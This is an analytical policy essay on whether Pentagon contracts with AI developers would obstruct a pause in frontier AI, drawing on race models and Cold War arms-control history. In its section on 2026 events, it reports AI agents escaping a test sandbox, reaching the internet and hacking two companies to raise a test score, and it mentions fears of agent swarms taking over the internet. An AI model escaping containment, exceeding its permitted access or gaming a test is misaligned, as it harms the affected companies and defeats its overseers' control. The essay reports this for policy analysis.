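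Governments can also pay for work that earns little, such as defending against foreign spies and researching how to control AI. The think tank FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* is a plan of this kind, and uses the same comparison with 1942 to argue for more careful development. It proposes that companies with security clearances do the riskiest research under special rules, and that all American AI companies follow rules on disclosing dangerous results.

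### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence becomes more dangerous as the value of winning it rises. They start from two assumptions made by the race's supporters, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival that is about to lose has good reason to attack first. A system strong enough to defeat a great power would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overwhelm democracy at home.

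Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma that officials have mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, both countries do best if neither races, and each would race only out of fear that the other will. Which game applies depends on whether a country would rather win alone or have nobody race. If winning alone probably means a war or a system nobody controls, mutual restraint is better even for the country in the lead.

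The argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions fully, as Aschenbrenner nearly does. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual military advantages can reject it, but then has less reason to want a crash program. A better reply is that even in a trust dilemma, where both countries would prefer to stop, an American president who expects China to race anyway should still race. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether each country could verify that the other had stopped. Large data centers are hard to hide, which makes verification easier, but an inspector cannot easily tell from outside what they are being used to train.

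*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because they think it would provoke an attack, though they want the United States to keep competing. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for AI dominance, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing data centers. A rival would do this whether it feared that the project would succeed or that its developers would lose control of the AI. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,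 and suggests that it could keep the peace.

Aschenbrenner also expects sabotage and concludes that the government must guard the data centers. But guards offer little protection against missiles, and if a project puts the country's chips in one place, a rival would have to hit fewer targets to destroy them.

One problem with deterrence is knowing when to act. Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack is unmistakable. But a company training a chatbot and a state trying to dominate the world might build identical data centers, so a rival could strike too early or notice the threat too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that the deterrence proposal needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites him among those who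 disagree about the proposal, and warns that an AI race would make war over Taiwan more likely.

### One national project or several companies

Security is the best argument for a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese agents have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. This claim is hard to check because the evidence would be secret. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) relies on a more cautious finding from the research organization RAND that stopping determined states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help.

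Neither claim requires a merger. The government could vet staff and protect data centers at several companies, much as it does for the separate contractors that build fighter jets and submarines. A single site is easier to guard, but a spy who gets inside would have access to everything.

The safety argument is more evenly balanced. A single project would have no domestic rivals, so it could slow down when a test goes wrong, and the government could halt it with one order. But it would still be racing China, and the commission wanted a national program in order to go faster. With several companies, if one misses a dangerous behavior in its models, another may find it, while a secret project has few outsiders to point out its mistakes.

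Aschenbrenner responds to fears about concentrated power by arguing that the power will be concentrated anyway. He would rather trust the government, with its courts, elections and generals who can refuse illegal orders, than an unelected chief executive. His concern about chief executives is reasonable, but the institutions he relies on check the government partly from outside, and combining the best AI companies with the armed forces would leave fewer people outside the government to do this.

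Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence of what a merged project would change. Anthropic could hold out because it was a separate company with other customers, and the Pentagon could replace Claude because it had other suppliers. A merged project would leave the Pentagon with one partner, and no company in it would be free to refuse. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's top officials, which would give Congress some say over who controls the models but not over how those officials use them.

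## How military ties could make a pause harder

No US administration has ordered AI companies to stop developing more capable models, so nobody knows how the armed forces or their suppliers would react. The claim that military ties would make a pause harder combines several predictions, because contract money, reliance on upgrades, fear of China, competition between suppliers, secrecy and personal interest would each obstruct a pause differently. Each should leave evidence that outsiders could look for now or find in earlier attempts to stop a military technology.

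### Contract money and the follow-on imperative

In the simplest account, a developer that earned much of its income from the Pentagon would oppose a pause that threatened its next contract, and officials who wanted to keep a good supplier in business would side with it.

Political science research on weapons makers gives some reason to believe that military ties could make a pause harder. Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, tested several explanations for the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations, including two he named himself. Under the "follow-on imperative", the government orders a similar weapon from a company that is finishing one, because it does not want to lose the production line. Under the "bail-out imperative", it gives the order to a company in financial trouble.

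The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents military suppliers, argued for steady orders in *Unseen Cost Industrial Base Consequences of Defense Strategy Choices* (2009) on the grounds that a company can shut down an unprofitable military line in weeks but needs years to rebuild the lost capability. Politicians make similar arguments. According to *Politics and Defense Capabilities* (2014), those who alter military programs keep citing future markets, national security or the industrial base, even when they may care more about jobs in their districts.

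A bomber factory needs new awards as old ones run out because the government is its only customer, and the government must keep buying or lose the factory. Frontier AI developers don't depend on defense awards in this way. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and can pay its researchers between defense contracts. It did get a follow-on of a kind when officials extended its 2025 agreement, but they added almost no money, and even the agreement's full ceiling is about one percent of the company's revenue.

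Kurth also found that his own explanation did not fit the decision to build MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Strategic and bureaucratic motives explained that decision better. So even among weapons makers, where the theory should work best, money was only part of the explanation. The bail-out imperative would matter for AI only if commercial investment collapsed, which has not happened.

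### Dependence on ever newer models

A choice can become harder to reverse even when little money is involved. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. The paper illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same color, repeating this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red starts at one half, then rises to two-thirds if the first ball is red and to three-quarters if the second is red too. The early draws are mostly luck, but they largely determine the final mix.

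Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist W. Brian Arthur, and the Pentagon has all of them:

- **Set-up costs.** The months that staff spend getting a model approved for a classified network pay off only if people go on using it.
- **Learning.** Operators get better at using a system with practice and invent new uses for it.
- **Coordination.** Maven becomes more useful to each headquarters as more of the others share data through it.
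- **Expectations.** Officers and contractors who expect AI to become standard prepare for it, which helps to make it standard.

Some economists doubt that this kind of lock-in matters much. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that markets usually correct a costly mistake, because investors can profit from the better alternative. Pierson replied that this kind of correction works poorly in politics. Nobody can patent a better institution, politicians have short time horizons, and the people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change.

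These forces clearly make language models harder to give up, and Maven even more so, but they don't obviously make it harder to keep this year's model for another year. Every upgrade disrupts work, so an operator who has just learned which of ChatGPT's answers to check might welcome a year without an upgrade.

Showing that the military depends on *newer* models therefore requires separate evidence, such as units that plan around abilities no released model has, or work that suffers when an upgrade is late. The official texts suggest such dependence. Hegseth made quick access to new models a primary buying criterion, and the D.C. Circuit majority assumed that the Pentagon could not make do with old ones. In practice, however, the Pentagon took more than six months to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. At that speed, it could get through much of a six-month pause by installing models it was already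 waiting for.

Cyber operations may be an exception, because an opponent with a newer model could find flaws that an older model misses. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos despite the ban suggests that at least one agency badly wanted a particular new capability.

### Fear of a rival's gain

A government may also refuse to pause because it expects a rival to carry on. If this fear matters, we would expect officials to cite the rival when they reject a slowdown, even with little evidence about how fast the rival is moving. American officials have done this. Michael Kuiken of the congressional commission, for example, argued for a crash program without waiting for evidence from the intelligence agencies.

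In a simple example of this fear, two countries each decide whether to pause. The table uses hypothetical numbers to show the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses.

1. Pausing is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average.
2. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2.
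3. Pausing is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* > 2/3.

Now suppose defense officials convince the government that pausing alone could lose a war, so that outcome falls from 0 to −4.

1. Pausing is worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4.
2. Racing is still worth *p* + 2.
3. Pausing is better when 8*p* − 4 > *p* + 2, which means *p* > 6/7.

The country still prefers a joint pause to any other outcome, but it would now pause only if it were at least 86 percent sure that its rival would too, up from 67 percent before.

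*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses similar tables, warns against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. The order matters because if racing alone were worth 5, the country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and no amount of trust would help. Supporters of a race see the situation as this kind of prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* disagrees, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race. In the example, a government that announces a race lowers its own *p*.

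The example so far leaves out the danger that makes people want a pause. Suppose a race by either country exposes both to a possible catastrophe, with an expected loss of 3 to each. The payoff from every outcome except the joint pause then falls by 3. With the original numbers, pausing is worth 7*p* − 3 and racing is worth *p* − 1, so the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/3. With the higher security stakes it drops from 6/7 to 3/5, so fear of the technology can offset much of the effect of fearing the rival.

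*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the advantage of coming first is so large that players deploy as if the catastrophe were impossible, however bad it would be. In the two-country example, this happens only if *p* is zero. A country certain that its rival will race faces the catastrophe whatever it does, so the danger doesn't affect its choice. If there is any real chance of a joint pause, a large enough danger makes pausing the better choice.

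Rivalry can make a race more dangerous even if nobody considers a pause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, where 0 means they do not care who wins and 1 means another team's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

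In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For each unit of safety a team gives up, its better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by *se*/*µ*, while the added risk of disaster if it wins lowers that payoff by 1/*n*. The team stops reducing safety when the two are equal, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stays at full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity of one half, the teams choose full safety. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to one half, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. With five teams and enmity still at 1, the risk of disaster is 80 percent.

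Military ties could plausibly raise enmity. A company regrets losing to a competitor, but a defense ministry may see a hostile country's victory as almost as bad as a catastrophe. Developers that supply the ministry could come to share that view.

The model leaves out a lot. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. The model also assumes a single winner, and the teams cannot inspect one another, make a deal or stop. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements and mergers as ways to escape the result. The percentages don't measure the real risk, but it is believable that people take less care when they dread the other side's success more.

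Biden warned of losing ground to competitors in October 2024, months before the Pentagon awarded the contracts. The contracts therefore did not create this fear, but they could strengthen it, because a military that relies on AI has more to lose when an opponent's AI improves.

### Replacing a developer that holds back

When one supplier refuses a job, the Pentagon can hire another, as it did after Google left Project Maven and again in 2026 after Anthropic kept its two limits. Other companies could see that refusing would lose them work and change very little.

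Both companies were resisting particular *uses* of AI. There is no public case of a developer losing military business because it delayed its next model, which would be needed to show that the risk of replacement also discourages a slowdown. Hegseth's 30-day rule would not penalize a developer for delaying a model, though his dislike of old models would count against that developer.

Commercial customers can replace a slow developer much faster than the Pentagon can, since most of them can switch models without a security review. Any customer also needs a competitor that is still improving its models. If the government stopped every American developer at once, a business could turn to a Chinese model, but the US armed forces could hardly do the same and would have to keep using the models they had. The risk of being replaced by the Pentagon is therefore a serious obstacle to one company pausing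 alone, but a small one to a national pause.

### Secrecy about risks

A pause would need public support, which would probably require public evidence of danger. If a model on a classified network hid a mistake from the officers using it, the incident report would be secret. Most voters would never hear about the incident, nor would researchers who could check whether other models behave the same way, and the developer might not either.

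Officials could hide evidence that a frontier model is dangerous, because the government has redacted key contract terms and a developer may not see how the military uses its model. There is no public case of officials doing this, but that is weak reassurance, since successful concealment would leave no public case either. However, the military runs models from the same families that companies sell to the public, so outsiders can find many of the dangers without seeing military records.

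In the race model, more openness can increase risk. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the risk in the two-team case with full enmity rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close competitor takes fewer safety precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can destroy the trust that an agreement needs. This effect probably matters more for a pause, because each side has to know that the other has stopped.

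### People and lobbies with a stake

Military ties also give some individuals a reason to keep development going. In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) named the unit's first four members: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research leader who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. They became part-time lieutenant colonels and were to advise on "targeted projects" and help the Army adopt technology quickly.

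Three more executives joined on June 10, 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports growing concern about conflicts of interest, because the members' companies hold billions of dollars in defense contracts. Sankar, for example, was both an Army officer and a Palantir executive when he played down the difficulty of replacing Claude in October 2026.

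These posts could make a pause harder if the executives used their access to argue against one or advised on rules that affect their employers' research, but there is no public sign of either. Their known task is to speed up adoption, which does not require faster development. The commissions do give seven people from the industry direct access to senior officers, and researchers who favor a pause have no similar unit.

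Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who prefer light national rules to state AI laws. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Some backers also have defense interests. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Anduril, and Joe Lonsdale, another backer, co-founded Palantir. But the fund campaigns mainly about regulation, which its backers would oppose even without defense interests. The industry is also divided on regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

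### The nuclear test moratorium

Nuclear testing is the closest historical parallel to AI development, because a test ban slows the development of better weapons but leaves existing ones in place. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests, and people around the world feared the fallout. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons program, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. But *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the AEC's internal studies were raising questions about radioactive strontium in food.

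The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958. On August 22, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviets did too. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) objected, and so did Edward Teller, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory. Lewis Strauss, who had just left as head of the AEC, took their case to Eisenhower, who told him that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future."

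Eisenhower could say this partly because he had other experts advising him. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly all classes of nuclear weapon. A halt can benefit the country in the lead, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same argument to President Kennedy in 1962.

The opponents then focused on the risk of cheating. Teller argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion so that it was too faint to detect, and Albert Latter of RAND developed a theory of how to do it. Hiding a 10-kiloton test would require a hole of about a million cubic meters, which several officials thought absurd, but nobody could prove it was impossible.

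Secrecy hid evidence that a nuclear test ban was easier to enforce than US officials believed. Air Force analysts overestimated how many small Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. After a July 1959 briefing that used their figures, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Soviet scientists had rightly disputed the numbers, and some Air Force scientists also had doubts. But the Air Force kept the work so secret that it took several years for anyone to find the error.

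The moratorium began to wear down the laboratories. Time's *The Atom* describes frustrated weapons scientists who reexamined old data, produced theories they could not test and in some cases moved to other fields. AIA later warned about this loss. The departures also show that a long pause can weaken the opposition to it, because some of the people with a stake in ending it leave.

The halt in nuclear testing lasted 34 months. By August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Kennedy was telling his advisers that the country should resume testing "fairly soon", although a scientific panel saw no urgent need. The Soviet Union tested first, on September 1. Kennedy ordered new American tests within days, after the third Soviet explosion. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. The Pentagon and the laboratories had pressed for tests throughout the halt without success.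 Kennedy might have given in to them in 1962, but the Soviet tests ended the halt before then.

The military had more success in 1963, when the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, mainly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted eight to ten a year and would have settled for five, while the Soviets offered two or three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, could have sunk the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they supported it with four safeguards:

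- an aggressive program of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly
- better ways to detect Soviet violations

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that their most serious worry about the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was "a euphoria in the West" that would make the United States less willing to spend on defense. President Kennedy promised Senate leaders in writing that he would carry out the safeguards the Chiefs wanted, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

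The promises kept weapons development going. The record of a 1963 congressional hearing lists an AEC letter about extra money for the weapons program, written a month after the vote. In 1971 a Pentagon official credited the underground tests with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The government also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready for atmospheric tests until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

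The Pentagon might well ask for a similar exception in an AI pause, such as permission to keep training models on classified networks. Companies would then stop the work that outsiders can see but continue the secret work. Other safeguards, such as better detection and a plan for restarting quickly, make pausing alone less dangerous without defeating the purpose of a pause. If they raise the value of pausing alone from 0 to 1 in the original two-country example, the threshold for pausing falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

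### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

Governments sometimes end military programs by their own decision. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and closed the American program to develop them, without waiting for a treaty. The program was substantial. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that filled bombs and spray tanks. The arsenal included two kinds of lethal agent, three that incapacitated people and two that killed crops.

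Fort Detrick had scientists, buildings and a budget to defend, just as the nuclear laboratories did. But the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). The foundation exists to honor Nixon, so its account may be flattering. It also mentions outside pressure from more than 5,000 scientists, whom the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had persuaded to sign a petition against biological weapons. Nixon reassigned Fort Detrick to cancer research, so at least part of the institution survived the end of its weapons program.

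New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* reports that the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program going throughout the Cold War, as President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. The United States had therefore stopped alone, which is the outcome governments fear most. It could do so because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and did not rely on biological ones for anything essential.

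AI is a much harder case because it already has everyday military uses that officers value and that nuclear weapons do not replace. In both historical cases, though, the military resisted less than one might expect when the president had a reason to stop and believed the country would remain safe. The military won its biggest concessions in 1963, when the Senate had to approve a permanent treaty.

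### Which obstacles have the best evidence

The ranking below is a judgment of how strong the evidence is that each mechanism would make a pause harder. Evidence about limits on use counts for less.

| Rank | Mechanism | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fear of a rival's gain | Officials cite it openly, and Soviet tests ended the 1958–61 halt | It is older than the AI contracts |
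| 2 | Replacement of a company that holds back | The Pentagon replaced Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 | Both cases concern limits on use, and a pause for all companies removes the problem |
| 3 | Dependence on newer models | The 30-day rule, and the Joint Chiefs' demand for continued testing in 1963 | The Pentagon is slow to install new models |
| 4 | Secrecy | Hidden data misled Eisenhower about verification | No known case involves frontier AI |
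| 5 | People and lobbies | The weapons laboratories won lasting support in 1963 | AI executives have access, but no known influence on a pause |
| 6 | Revenue | Kurth's follow-on pattern in weapons buying | The known sums are tiny for most developers |

The first ranks far above the second. The middle three are close together, and a single leaked document about a dangerous classified model would move secrecy up the list. Replacement would rank first for a company considering a pause on its own.

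### Whether defense adds much to commercial pressure

This section may exaggerate the importance of defense. Four technology companies planned capital investment for 2026 that was about 800 times the combined ceiling of the 2025 Pentagon awards. Investors expect a return on that money, and a developer that falls behind can lose customers within weeks. Companies would race under those conditions even if they had no military customers.

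An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but the companies did not pause. Military ties cannot have been the reason, because OpenAI still banned military use of its models and the Pentagon had not yet signed contracts with frontier developers like those of 2025.

The other is Anthropic's experience in 2026. The government barred the company from Pentagon systems, yet Anthropic continued to train new models, and in November one of them ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index. If defense work greatly sped up AI development, Anthropic should have fallen behind. The company still had civilian customers and investors, so its experience does not show what would happen if it lost those too, but it suggests that a frontier developer can stay competitive without Pentagon work.

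The objection is probably right about the pace of development but less convincing about a pause, because companies and investors would not be the only ones deciding. Only the government could impose a mandatory pause, and governments already delay some profitable products, such as new drugs, for safety. Military ties give some of the officials involved in that decision a reason to oppose a pause, because the Pentagon would be advising the president on whether to interrupt improvements to systems it uses every day.

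US politicians do not always accept security arguments. The Senate refused to block state AI laws, and Eisenhower overruled his own weapons officials when he thought the country was ahead. But he and Nixon were stopping programs that the government paid for, while a president who wanted to pause AI would first need legal power over private companies. Congress would probably have to grant that power, and the armed forces would then have the same opportunity as in 1963 to demand concessions in return for their support.

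## What the 2026 attempts to slow AI development show

In 2026 the heads of several companies that supply AI to the Pentagon publicly asked for slower development. This was a limited first test of whether military ties make a slowdown harder. If contracts kept developers from speaking publicly about the pace of development, these executives would probably have stayed silent. Officials would probably have cited the armed forces' need for new models when they rejected the proposals if that need were a decisive obstacle.

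### The July letter

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

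OpenAI already had an agreement to supply models for classified networks, so its pause gives some evidence of how the Pentagon treats a supplier that temporarily stops training. No penalty is publicly known, and ChatGPT became available on the GenAI.mil portal less than six weeks after the disclosure. This evidence is weak, because a pause of a few days would hardly affect a customer.

On July 28, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed, including some senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

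The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate one. One such tool might let an inspector confirm that a data center is serving customers and not training a new model. OpenAI supported the idea in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". The newsletter argues for laying the groundwork early, since governments that wait may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods.

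Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed this letter and OpenAI endorsed it, though asking the government to develop tools commits a company to very little. Executives treated the employee letters about military use very differently. Google confirmed its classified deal the day after more than 600 employees had asked it to refuse.

### Amodei's September call

On September 12, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared a repeat of the OpenAI breach with more capable agents. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

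He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are capable enough to learn from, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so. Amodei warned that some useful agreements between companies were "legally challenging"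 and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the whole sequence took nine hours. All three lead organizations whose models the Pentagon uses, so their contracts evidently did not stop them from calling for a slower pace.

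They may have given up little by backing a limit that would also bind their competitors, though, especially if they doubted it would ever take effect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

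Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with the call. Nvidia also has an agreement covering the Pentagon's classified networks, but it has a more obvious reason to object, since a slowdown could reduce demand for its chips.

### How much the November plan would slow development

On November 30 Amodei turned the idea into an outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

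- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
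- Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

The last principle could amount to a pause for a company whose safeguards had fallen behind, but Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The waiting period has attracted the most attention. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. The wait would delay research by less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research *k* times as fast, then in a wait of *W* days, researchers do work that would have taken *W*/*k* days with the new model. The wait therefore delays them by *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

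| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 25% faster | Delay if it makes research twice as fast | Most that six such waits could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 540 days |

The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure covers all the AI help Anthropic gets, so one new model probably speeds up progress by less than a factor of two. If self-improvement accelerated sharply and *k* became very large, the delay would approach the full length of the wait. The rule would therefore have the most effect when progress was fastest, which is when Amodei wants a limit.

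Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85.

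Häggström assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits could add at most 12 weeks under Anthropic's rule, but 12 to 18 months under the proposed law, which is within the range Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Häggström's criticism is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's rule than against what Amodei wants Congress to require.

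Anthropic also made some larger sacrifices. It postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better protection against misuse. It said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

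The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent that morning, so investors did not immediately react badly to the delay. Military pressure is unlikely to explain the short wait, because the Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic from its systems.

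The proposed wait would also have little effect on the armed forces at first. It would restrict using a new model for research on more capable AI, but not selling it. The Pentagon could install the model within 30 days of its release, as Hegseth's strategy requires, while the developer was still waiting to use it for research. But the wait would delay later models, and if a government blocked a training run, the Pentagon might never get the resulting model.

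The larger security problem is competition from China. According to Parekh, Amodei believes American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead and four would use up nearly a year, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep tight controls on exports to China alongside any slowdown.

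Other companies made proposals the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each developer proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond human understanding. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Amodei's main competitors were thus asking for limits of their own. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, which may be true of his particular plan.

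### David Sacks's reply

The best-known opponent of these proposals is David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline the companies, without a system of government approvals.

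Sacks was right that nothing stops a company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic then showed. But that company may lose customers to competitors that carry on, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Liability discourages a company from causing damage it would have to pay for, but it is a weaker deterrent against an accident that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, because no AI developer could pay that much.

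Sacks replied to the November plan by calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use regulation to shut out competitors. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that such requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's rules would cover only companies near the frontier, so this objection is weaker against them than it would be against rules for every model. It has more force for startups trying to reach the frontier, because they would face the costs just as they caught up.

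Bolt, Constantin, and VandeHei and Allen report objections about competition and the role of government, but none about the armed forces needing new models quickly. Amodei made the clearest security argument against a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wrote this while the Pentagon was excluding his company, which suggests that a developer can oppose a pause on security grounds without having military business to protect.

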